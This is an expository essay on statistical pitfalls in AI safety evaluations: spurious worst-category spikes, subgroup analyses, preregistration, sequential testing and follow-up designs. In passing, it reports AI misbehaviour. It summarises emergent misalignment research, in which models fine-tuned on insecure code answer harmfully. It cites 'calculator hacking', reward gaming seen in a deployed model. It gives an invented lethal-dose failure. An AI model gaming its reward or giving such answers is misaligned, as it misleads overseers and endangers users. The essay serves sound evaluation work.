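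Merging or splitting categories can make weak evidence look stronger. Merging the worst category in the example with one that had two failures lowers the p-value from 0.013 to 0.003, but there are 780 possible pairs. Allowing only pairs within the same family, such as two kinds of cybercrime, would still leave 80 pairs and a 17% chance of finding one this bad.

Hidden comparisons can arise even if she runs only one test. Suppose she names medical advice in advance but leaves its boundaries vague. If it has three failures, she tests it alone. If it doesn't, she may merge it with mental health, nutrition or both, and call the result significant if the larger category passes its own 5% test. This triples her chance of a false alarm, from 1.3% to 3.9%. The increase applies even when medical advice has three failures and she never considers merging, because she would have merged the categories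 if the results had been different.

Gelman and Loken called this problem the garden of forking paths in 2013. Vaccaro argues that it is worse in experiments on AI, where a researcher can try another prompt, model or setting in seconds for a few cents. She simulated 2,430 versions of an experiment on anchoring, the tendency of estimates to move toward a number mentioned beforehand. The models showed strong anchoring in some versions, none in others, and the opposite effect in others. A researcher could pick three models that agree and present each as confirming the others.

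Some category boundaries are unnecessary. *Effect Modification Analyses in Individual Participant Data Meta-Analyses*, a review of medical research, recommends analysing quantities such as age on their natural scale, because grouping them discards information and the choice of cut-off can bias the result. METR's curve treats task length this way, so there are no bin edges to adjust after the results are seen.

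### Aspirin and star signs

Medical researchers have argued about small categories for decades, because doctors want to know which patients a treatment helps. In the 1980s, the ISIS-2 trial randomly assigned about 17,000 people with suspected heart attacks to aspirin or a placebo. After a month, 804 of the 8,587 patients given aspirin had died of vascular causes, compared with 1,016 of the 8,600 given the placebo. According to SHEU, a British health education organisation, Richard Peto and his colleagues were asked for more subgroup results and agreed, but first published an analysis by star sign.

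| Star sign | Deaths with aspirin | Deaths with placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Libra or Gemini | 150 | 147 |
| All others | 654 | 869 |
| Everyone | 804 | 1,016 |

Aspirin seemed useless for patients born under Libra or Gemini and seemed to halve the death rate for Capricorns. *Current misconception 3* (Peto, 2011) explains that the researchers looked at the results for all 12 star signs and then combined the two least promising. If aspirin worked equally well for every sign, each sign would have roughly a 7% chance of showing no benefit, and there would be about a one in five chance that at least two signs showed none. Each sign had around 150 deaths, which is far more than the number of failures in most safety categories.

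A plausible subgroup result can mislead people for years. *A Critical Examination of Subgroup Analyses* describes a 1978 study of aspirin after minor strokes in 585 patients, only 179 of them women. The women did not appear to benefit, and the US Food and Drug Administration approved aspirin for this purpose only in men until 1998.

Researchers in a later trial were more careful. Among participants aged 85 or older, 14 who took aspirin had an ischaemic stroke (one caused by a blockage), compared with 24 who took a placebo. The confidence interval just excluded no effect. *Low-Dose Aspirin and the Risk of Stroke and Intracerebral Bleeding* reports that the researchers discounted this result because the numbers were small and because a test of whether aspirin's effect differed between age groups gave a p-value of 0.15. That test serves the same purpose as a homogeneity test of AI evaluation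 categories.

Peto gives more weight to a subgroup result when the researchers named a single subgroup in advance, had a good reason for choosing it, and predicted the direction of the difference. For example, some trials of clot-dissolving drugs planned to divide patients by the delay before treatment, because earlier treatment should work better. He warns that naming several subgroups in advance can still produce seriously wrong answers.

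Credibility checklists consider when a hypothesis was set, along with other criteria. One of the best known is ICEMAN, which is used to assess claims that a treatment works differently in different groups. According to *Characteristics and interpretation of subgroup analyses based on tumour characteristics*, its questions for clinical trials include whether researchers correctly predicted the direction of the difference, whether earlier evidence supports it, and whether a statistical test makes chance an unlikely explanation. *Nonlinear effects and effect modification at the participant-level in IPD meta-analysis* notes that ICEMAN also gives credit for not cutting continuous measurements into categories. An older list by Sun and colleagues has ten criteria covering the study's design, its analysis and the wider context. It produces no total score, so *Systematic evaluation of subgroup analyses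 of inhaled treprostinil in pulmonary hypertension* calls the final judgement partly a matter of interpretation.

The worst category in the invented example would do badly on the main ICEMAN questions. The evaluator didn't predict that it would be worst, no earlier evidence supports the result, and chance is a likely explanation under the homogeneity test. But a low rating would not show that the category is safe. *Effectiveness of dual active ingredient insecticide-treated nets in preventing malaria*, a review that used ICEMAN, rated one apparent difference as having very low credibility and added that the instrument is not meant to rule out a true difference.

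Medical researchers also recognise that planning an analysis in advance doesn't make up for a small sample. *Efficacy and safety of Yinaokang capsules on functional recovery*, the protocol for a pilot trial in stroke patients, names its subgroups in advance but treats their results as exploratory. The researchers will plot the subgroup results only if a test for differences between subgroups gives a p-value below 0.10, and even then they will describe the pattern as something for later trials to check.

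### Chosen and preregistered questions about misalignment

Research on emergent misalignment shows that both the questions and the grading can affect a result. In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that a language model trained on insecure code could start behaving badly in unrelated conversations. They tested models on eight hand-picked questions and 48 preregistered ones.

A few striking answers to hand-picked questions can show that the behaviour exists, but the rate on those questions depends on how the researchers picked them. In the invented safety test, the eight worst categories have 13 failures in 200 prompts, or 6.5%, although the model's true rate is 2%. The preregistered set gives a better idea of how common misaligned answers are across many kinds of question. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes emergent misalignment as broad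 but uneven across questions, so the choice of questions matters even without sampling noise.

A later student project at Georgia Tech used both sets. The students trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, on ordinary datasets covering medicine, finance, customer support, cybersecurity and fiction. They then asked it each of the 48 questions 15 times and reported the share of misaligned answers by category. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* explains that they first used the original grading method, then read the answers it had marked as misaligned. Many were bad for other reasons. For example, a model trained on fiction sometimes drifted into storytelling when a user asked a serious question.

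The students rewrote the grader's instructions to exclude such answers, and the measured rates fell. Finance and fiction training still appeared to produce traces of misalignment on some types of question, but the pattern was inconsistent across categories. Results on the eight hand-picked questions did not change the students' conclusions.

The questions were fixed in advance, but the students wrote the new definition of a misaligned answer after reading the answers, so the lower rates are a post-hoc finding. The new definition may still be the better one, and they sensibly published results under both. Jan Betley replied that he had also revised his grading instructions many times during the original work and checked them by hand. He thinks a few wrongly included answers matter less for showing that emergent misalignment exists than for claiming that one model has more of it than another.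 To support a comparison between models, researchers could now apply the revised instructions, without further changes, to new models.

Each model answered 48 questions 15 times each, so the effective sample size is closer to 48 than to the total of 720 answers, and each category contains only some of those questions.

### Preregistration in AI evaluation

Several groups have recently proposed preregistering AI evaluations. *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, divides an evaluation into six phases and places registration at the end of the third, after the evaluators have chosen their goals, methods and analysis but before they collect data. The evaluators then explain every departure from the plan in their final report. The paper mentions earlier recommendations, including RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025), and notes that the UK's AI Security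 Institute already uses preregistration. The registered plan need not be public, which could help if publishing the prompts would spoil the test or spread dangerous information.

Few AI evaluations appear to be preregistered. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) introduces a standard format for reporting evaluations. The format leaves most commitments made before a test to separate preregistration systems. A grant applicant on Manifund, a funding platform, says the format's preregistration field was empty for all 635 benchmarks examined. The applicant was seeking money for a registration tool, so this figure deserves some caution.

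Preregistration is also harder to trust when the model being tested is already public, because a researcher could run the test privately, find the worst category and then "predict" it. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes a way to prevent this in studies that use language models as measuring instruments. Researchers register their prompts, settings and analysis, along with rules for which future models are eligible, and then run the study on the first eligible model released. In the period studied, the average wait would have been about two weeks.

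The researchers tested the idea on two tasks with no real effect to find. In one, models looked for AI-written text in peer reviews from 2020, before such tools were widely available. In the other, models judged which of two consecutive days' food diaries had fewer calories, although the second day was not lower on average. The researchers tried 11 combinations of prompts and settings on 20 models, and counted a false finding if a model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written or picked the second day at least 53% of the time.

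| Task | False findings with a later model to check | Disappeared on the next model |
|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews | 23 | 17 (74%) |
| Food diaries | 44 | 32 (73%) |

In the preregistered part of the study, six of seven false findings disappeared on the next model.

Many of the food-diary findings were probably noise rather than lasting effects of a biased prompt. Each rate came from 100 pairs of diaries and had a standard error of about 5 points, so 53% is well within the normal variation around 50%. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that a conventional 5% test would require 59%. In their published results, 44 of 184 usable rates (24%) reached 53%. When one model reached 53%, the next model also did so 27% of the time, barely above the overall 24%. New data are good at removing findings caused by noise, but the experiment is weaker evidence about prompts that mislead every model in the same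 way.

This method doesn't suit an evaluator who wants to know about a particular model, because she can't replace it with the next model. She could instead register her hypothesis and then have someone write new prompts.

A registered plan is useful only if readers can compare it with what the researchers did. *Safety Under Scaffolding* had planned to use fresh questions in a second phase but reused 600 from the first, and it described the results without running the registered tests. *IatroBench* (2026), which measures whether models withhold medical information, replaced one registered test with a description of the pattern. Its plan had warned that six models would give that test little power. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) published a list of every change that affected a claim, and included a hypothesis that failed as registered.

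The form of registration also matters. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) stored its plan in the researchers' own version-control system and recorded a digital fingerprint of the experiment's settings, which would reveal later edits. The paper acknowledges that this differs from an entry in an outside registry, where an independent party records the date.

### Timing or plausibility

Defenders of preregistration emphasise that it controls error rates. An evaluator who fixes one category and one 5% test in advance will raise a false alarm in at most 5% of the evaluations where nothing is wrong, whatever anyone believed about the category beforehand. Without a record of that choice, readers can't tell how many other tests she would have accepted. In support, Vaccaro cites a project that repeated published psychology studies and found significant results in only 36% of the repetitions, compared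 with 97% of the originals. Vaccaro also notes that preregistered studies tend to report smaller effects and more negative results, though this could partly be because researchers register different kinds of study.

Economists who use AI models as simulated people have questioned whether registration is worthwhile when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that low costs make registration more necessary, because expense no longer limits how many versions a researcher can try. She answers the complaint that registration would discourage discovery by saying that researchers can still explore as long as they label the results as exploratory.

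Critics such as Szollosi and colleagues and Devezer and colleagues argue that preregistration doesn't make a theory good and isn't necessary for a sound inference. A bad theory can make a lucky prediction, and an evaluator who reports all 40 categories and models them together may reach a sound conclusion without predicting anything. *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling* points out that registration also doesn't ensure that a test measures the right thing. If a grader wrongly flags every mention of a drug dose, a registered prediction that medical advice will have the most failures will probably come true, even if the model is no worse at medical advice than in other categories.

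A Bayesian analysis depends on how plausible the weakness was before the test, regardless of when someone wrote it down. In the two-group model from the section on borrowing information, one category in 40 had a 20% failure rate and the rest had a 2% rate, so a category with three failures had a 23% chance of being a weak one. If an earlier version of the model had often failed on medical advice, the evaluator might instead give that category a 50% chance of being weak before the test. Three failures are 11.5 times as likely at a 20% rate as at 2%, so they would raise that chance to 92%.

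The two approaches can therefore disagree about the same three failures.

| How the evaluator came to the category | Significance test | Probability of a 20% failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Named in advance because an earlier model failed there | Significant, p = 0.013 | 92% |
| Named in advance by drawing lots | Significant, p = 0.013 | 23% |
| Noticed afterwards, though an earlier model had failed there | Not significant after correction for 40 categories | 92% |
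| Noticed afterwards, with no earlier evidence | Not significant after correction for 40 categories | 23% |

The test and the Bayesian analysis disagree most clearly in the two middle rows. When the evaluator picks the category by lot, the test protects her against frequent false alarms but gives her no reason to think this category more dangerous than any other. The Bayesian analysis handles that case better. In the third row, it also uses the earlier model's failures, which the corrected test leaves out because she didn't register a prediction.

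However, the third row is also where she could most easily fool herself. After seeing a spike in medical advice, she might remember a few complaints from doctors and decide that even odds had been reasonable. If the spike had been in financial fraud, she might have remembered something else. Test results for the earlier model, dated before the new test, would justify even odds much better. A Bayesian can guard against this temptation by recording the prior probability for each category before running the prompts.

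## What to do with an unexpected spike

Three failures in 25 prompts can support the claim that the model is capable of this kind of failure, which a single genuine transcript is enough to establish. They can also support the claim that the model fails more often in this category than in others, but if nobody predicted the spike, that claim needs to be tested on fresh data.

### What one transcript proves

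Suppose one of the three failed responses recommends a lethal dose of a common drug. The evaluator reads it to rule out a grading mistake, as OpenAI's researchers did with some of GPT-5's flagged outputs, then reruns the prompt and gets a similar answer. She now knows that the model can do this, whether she chose the category in advance or because it scored worst out of 40.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* expresses this as a likelihood ratio. If a checking procedure wrongly confirms a failure with probability ε, a confirmed failure is 1/ε times as likely from a model that can fail this way as from one that cannot. If ε is 1%, the ratio is 100. A clean result barely changes the odds, because a model that can fail this way but rarely does would usually produce one too.

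The same transcript is weak evidence about the failure rate. In a category of 25 prompts, the chance of exactly one failure is 31% if the underlying rate is 2%, and 14% if it is 12%. One failure therefore slightly favours the lower rate, however shocking the transcript is.

Which claim matters more depends on the harm. A single usable set of instructions for a biological weapon may justify new safeguards. For careless legal advice, a developer mostly needs to know how often the model gives it.

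### Why the worst score usually falls

If the evaluator ran 25 new prompts in her worst category, she would expect an average of 0.5 failures rather than three, and would probably see none. This is regression to the mean. She picked the category for its high failure count, which was partly due to bad luck that doesn't carry over to new prompts.

On a second test of the same size, the 24 categories with no failures would have about 12 failures in total, and the four categories with two or more failures would drop from nine in total to about two. If the developer had retrained the model on those four categories between the tests, the drop would look like a success even if the training had done nothing.

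When categories really differ, the worst score usually falls only part of the way toward the overall average the next time. The shrunken estimate from the section on borrowing information is a forecast of that next score. If the real spread between categories is 3 points, a category that scored 12% would score about 7% on average.

Rerunning the original 25 prompts can't show whether the spike was noise, because a consistent model would fail the same three again. Adding the old results to new ones makes a false alarm more likely. With 150 new prompts, the combined set would have 175, and eight failures would be significant against a 2% rate. The evaluator already has three, so she would need only five more, and a model with a true failure rate of 2% would produce at least that many 18% of the time.

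### A follow-up with 150 fresh prompts

The evaluator should test the new prompts separately from those that produced the spike. At a 2% failure rate, 150 new prompts produce three failures on average, and at 12% they produce 18. She decides beforehand to count seven or more failures as confirmation. She doesn't need to correct for multiple comparisons because she chose the category before running the new prompts.

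| Underlying failure rate | Expected failures in 150 | Chance of seven or more |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3 | 3% |
| 3% | 4.5 | 17% |
| 4% | 6 | 39% |
| 5% | 7.5 | 63% |
| 6% | 9 | 80% |
| 8% | 12 | 96% |
| 12% | 18 | 99.9% |

The rule almost always distinguishes a 2% failure rate from a 12% one, but it misses a doubling to 4% more than half the time. Having fewer than seven failures therefore doesn't show that the category is normal. Six failures, for example, give a Wilson interval from 1.8% to 8.5%, which rules out the original 12% but not 8%, four times the usual rate. She needs more prompts if a rate of 4% would matter.

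The new prompts must come from the same kind of source as the old ones. If she just rewords the three prompts that failed, she will learn how far those failures extend, but she will probably overestimate the category's failure rate. She should also keep the grader's instructions unchanged and read the flagged responses.

This procedure produces few false alarms. With 40 equal categories, an average of about one category in every two evaluations would reach three failures by chance, and the follow-up would confirm 3% of those. Fewer than one evaluation in 50 would therefore end with a falsely confirmed weakness.

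Missed weaknesses are more common, because a category with a 10% failure rate has three or more failures in the first test only 46% of the time. Following up every category with two or more failures would raise that to 73%, but it would also raise the average number of prompts used on healthy categories from about 80 to about 530.

### Stopping early

The evaluator can stop before running all 150 prompts if she sees a seventh failure, because the remaining prompts can't change the outcome. At a 12% failure rate, reaching the seventh failure takes 58 prompts on average.

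She can't run an ordinary 5% test after every prompt and stop the first time it is significant. At a 2% failure rate, that would give her about a 15% chance of a false alarm within 150 prompts. Hsu and Shekhar (2026) point out in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* that ordinary confidence intervals have the same weakness. Their coverage holds when the number of questions is chosen in advance, but can fail if the results determine when to stop.

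E-values avoid this problem. An e-value measures evidence, is never negative, and averages at most 1 when there is no real effect. Without a real effect, it therefore reaches 20 at most 5% of the time. *Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* (2025) gives the general rule of rejecting the no-effect hypothesis when the e-value reaches 1/α, for a false-alarm rate of α.

To test 2% against 12%, the evaluator starts at 1 and multiplies after each prompt by how much likelier the result is at 12%:

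failure: 0.12/0.02 = 6

pass: 0.88/0.98 ≈ 0.898

If the true rate is 2%, the average multiplier is 0.02 × 6 + 0.98 × 0.898 = 1, so the running product behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. A gambler who starts with one dollar has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however long she plays, so the evaluator may check the product after every prompt. *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026) notes that this method is equivalent to Abraham Wald's sequential test without its lower limit for accepting that there is no effect.

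At a true failure rate of 12%, the product reaches 20 after about 30 prompts on average. But at 6%, it reaches 20 within 150 prompts only about 58% of the time, compared with 80% for the fixed rule. Below about 5.7%, the product tends to shrink, because the passes together lower it more than the failures raise it. A sequential test tuned to a large problem finds it quickly but is more likely to miss moderate ones.

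E-values also show how weak the evidence from the original spike was. If the evaluator had chosen the 12% alternative beforehand, three failures in 25 would give an e-value of 20.2, just enough to count as significant in a category named in advance. But the average of several e-values is also an e-value, and the average over all 40 categories is 0.9, so the 40 results together contain no evidence of a weak category.

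Confidence sequences apply the same idea to intervals, which stay valid no matter how often someone checks the results. Hsu and Shekhar narrow their intervals by using earlier models' results to choose the next question, though choosing questions at random sometimes worked better.

*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) presents software from the UK's AI Security Institute that ends an evaluation once its estimates are precise enough. In nine tests of 200 items with ten runs each, it would have skipped 57% to 97% of the planned trials and changed the scores little.

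However, those tests used a target interval 5 points wide, which is too coarse to tell a 2% failure rate from 4%. The software applies an extra safeguard when measured performance falls below 1%, because rare successes at a dangerous task matter. If an evaluator codes a safe response as a success, a model with rare safety failures will score near 100%, and that safeguard won't apply. She should code the failure as the event to detect.

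Another reason to keep testing is that some kinds of failure may not have appeared yet. The Good-Turing method estimates the chance that the next test will reveal a new kind by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of tests. In the invented example, if each category counts as a kind, 12 kinds appeared exactly once in 1,000 tests, so the estimate is 1.2%. The true chance is also 1.2%, because the 24 categories with no failures so far contain 60% of the prompts, and the model fails 2% of those.

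Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) developed an upper bound on this chance in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*. Testers can check the bound as often as they like and stop when it falls below a limit set in advance. On records of real coding agents, it was tighter than a simple Good-Turing bound that is valid at only one fixed time.

### Finding with one half and checking with the other

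An evaluator who can't get new prompts can split the ones she has into two halves. She looks for weak categories in one half, writes down the ones she finds, and tests only those in the other half.

Picking the worst category on some of the prompts and testing it on the rest works poorly when each category has 25 prompts. Suppose one category has a 20% failure rate and the other 39 have 2%. If an evaluator picks the worst category using 12 prompts from each and tests it on its remaining 13, she will find and confirm the weak one about 48% of the time. Testing all 40 categories on their full 25 prompts, with a Bonferroni correction, would flag it 58% of the time.

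Splitting the data in half is more useful when the analyst drew the categories from the data. Correcting for multiple comparisons requires a count of the comparisons, and nobody can count all the groupings she might have noticed while reading transcripts. Testing on a held-out half doesn't require that count, as long as she uses that half only once. She should keep all prompts from the same template in the same half, or the second half will partly repeat the first.

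Medical researchers use the same design. Acharya and Yener (2026), in *From Unsupervised Subgroups to Hypothetical State-Intervention Policies*, compared several ways of grouping people to decide whom a health intervention should reach first. They fixed the groups and their ranking in one part of the data, then evaluated the resulting policies on held-out people. Different methods came out ahead in different experiments, but no difference between them remained significant after Holm's correction, so they rightly describe the winners as leading only in the point estimates.

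A held-out half can still share a flaw with the first half. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026) describes an OpenAI method that replays past ChatGPT conversations with an unreleased model. Researchers audit the responses for new kinds of misbehaviour, freeze a grader for each kind, and estimate how common each will be. After release, they run the same graders on real conversations.

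Williams and colleagues used simulated conversations to predict the rates of 20 categories for GPT-5.4. Their worst prediction was for "calculator hacking", a way of gaming the training reward that had appeared in GPT-5.1. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute most of this error to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. More simulated conversations would not have fixed it, and checking the prediction against a held-out half of them would have seemed to confirm the wrong figure.

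### Automated searches for weak groups

Software can also look for weak groups that nobody has defined as categories. Researchers call such a group a slice. *Domino* (2022) counts a model as weak on a slice if its average performance there is worse than elsewhere by more than a chosen margin.

*Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (Chung, Kraska and colleagues, 2018) describes Slice Finder, an early tool for tables with features such as age and occupation. The tool starts with groups that share one feature, such as married people. It flags a group if the model's errors are significantly worse there and the difference is large enough to matter. It then adds a further condition to the groups it did not flag and repeats the search.

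Slice Finder controls false finds with a method called alpha-investing, because nobody knows beforehand how many groups the search will test. The search begins with a small budget of false-alarm risk. Each test uses some or all of the budget, and each find adds to it. This keeps the expected number of false finds below a set share of the expected number of all finds. Slice Finder uses its whole budget on each test, so it tests the largest groups first, where it is most likely to find real problems.

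Chung and colleagues left out the significance test in most of their experiments. Without it, a decision-tree version of the search, run on a set of 30,000 people, returned a slice among its top five that was defined by four conditions and contained only seven people.

Even a real cluster of errors can suggest the wrong explanation. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023), 15 computer science students looked at groups of photos in which a model had often failed to detect an object, and described each group. The researchers then measured the model's accuracy on new photos that matched each description, and counted the description as correct if accuracy was at least 20 points below the average for that object.

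| Source of the photos | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Domino | 73% |
| PlaneSpot, another search method | 49% |
| Random errors | 35% |
| All 136 descriptions they could check | 51% |

Only Domino did significantly better than randomly chosen errors. Descriptions that fitted nearly all the photos in a group were no more likely to be correct than those that fitted fewer. Johnson and colleagues suggest that the search methods pick out the errors within a larger group. For example, a set of missed trains in snow may look convincing even though the model finds most trains in snow. The check was also noisy, because each description had only 15 to 40 matching photos, which gives a standard error of about 8 to 13 points at 50% accuracy.

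The remedy is to collect all the examples that fit the description, including those the model got right. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) presents SemSlicer, a tool for doing this, and treats the results of automated discovery as hypotheses for SemSlicer to check.

Newer systems search for weaknesses in language models. *EvalTree* (2025) arranges a model's capabilities in a tree and measures the accuracy of its weakness profiles on a separate test set. *FailureScope* (2026) groups the failures of 18 models and checks whether the groups predict failures in a model left out of the analysis. These checks guard against mistaking a quirk of the search data for a real weakness.

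More failures can produce more clusters of them even if the pattern stays the same. In the invented example, a model with a 1% failure rate in every category would have failures in about nine of the 40 categories, and a model with a 2% rate would have them in about 16. *ProbeLLM* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.86 between models' error rates and their number of failure clusters, and takes this as a sign that models with higher error rates fail in more diverse ways. The larger number of failures could also explain the correlation.

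### Whether to act before the evidence is in

People disagree about what to do while a spike is unconfirmed. Those most concerned about severe harm would act on weak evidence. OpenAI did this when it classified GPT-5's reasoning model as highly capable in biology and chemistry and activated the matching safeguards. It acknowledged having no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

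*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* gives a formula for this reasoning. If releasing an unsafe model is L times as bad as delaying a safe one, the developer should delay release when the probability that the model is unsafe exceeds 1/(1 + L). With L = 100, the threshold is about 1%.

The objection to such a low threshold is that it flags far too many categories. In the two-group model from the section on borrowing information, where one category in 40 has a 20% failure rate, a category with three failures has a 23% chance of being dangerous. The chance is 2.4% with two failures and 0.2% with one. In the invented example, the evaluator would act on four categories with L = 100 and on all 16 that had any failure with L = 1,000, even though all 16 are normal.

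Johnson and colleagues warn that acting on a wrong hypothesis wastes effort and may make a model worse for other groups. A developer who trains against an imaginary weakness in medical advice may produce a model that refuses harmless medical questions. Regression to the mean would then make the training appear to have worked.

This disagreement is partly about which action to take. Suppose running 150 follow-up prompts has a loss of 1, retraining has a loss of 10, including its side effects, and leaving a dangerous category alone has a loss of 100. These values are invented. The last column uses the 23% chance that a category with three failures is dangerous.

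| Action | Cost if the true rate is 2% | Cost if it is 20% | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 100 | 23 |
| Retrain at once | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Test 150 prompts, and retrain after seven or more failures | 1.3 | 11 | 3.5 |

With these values, testing first has the lowest expected loss whenever the chance of danger is between about 1.5% and 90%. The categories with two failures fall within that range. The possibility of severe harm is therefore a good reason to test after a weak signal, but it rarely justifies acting before testing.

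The table doesn't account for people being hurt during the test. If the model is already in use and the possible harm is serious, the developer can restrict the affected requests until the results arrive. Restrictions are easier to reverse than training, and a false alarm would mean a few days of unnecessary refusals.

### A reporting form for sparse categories

Readers can judge a spike only if they know how the evaluator found it. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* proposes a form for reporting results with no failures. Evaluators would fill it in for each category, giving exact counts, the number of answers per prompt and the effective sample size. In nine public documents from AI developers, the paper found only one harm rate with both an exact numerator and denominator.

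A form for spikes also needs to include how many categories the evaluator examined and whether she expected this result. If financial fraud were the worst category in the invented example, she could fill in the form as follows.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Result | 3 failures in 25 prompts, one answer each |
| Related prompts | None, so the effective sample size is 25 |
| 95% interval | 2.5% to 31.2% (Clopper-Pearson), not adjusted for choosing the worst category |
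| All other categories | 18 failures in 975 prompts |
| Categories examined | 40, with a 41% chance of at least one result this bad if all had a 2% rate |
| Predicted beforehand | No |
| Transcripts | All three read and confirmed as failures; two recurred when rerun |
| Claim | The model can give this kind of help with fraud. Whether it does so more often than it fails elsewhere is unknown. |
| Follow-up | 150 new prompts with the same grader; seven or more failures will count as confirmation |

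She should fill in the first four rows for every category, including the 24 with no failures, and publish the follow-up result whether or not it confirms the spike. The follow-up will confirm a spike by chance in about one healthy category in 30, and readers can account for that only if they also know about the spikes that disappeared.
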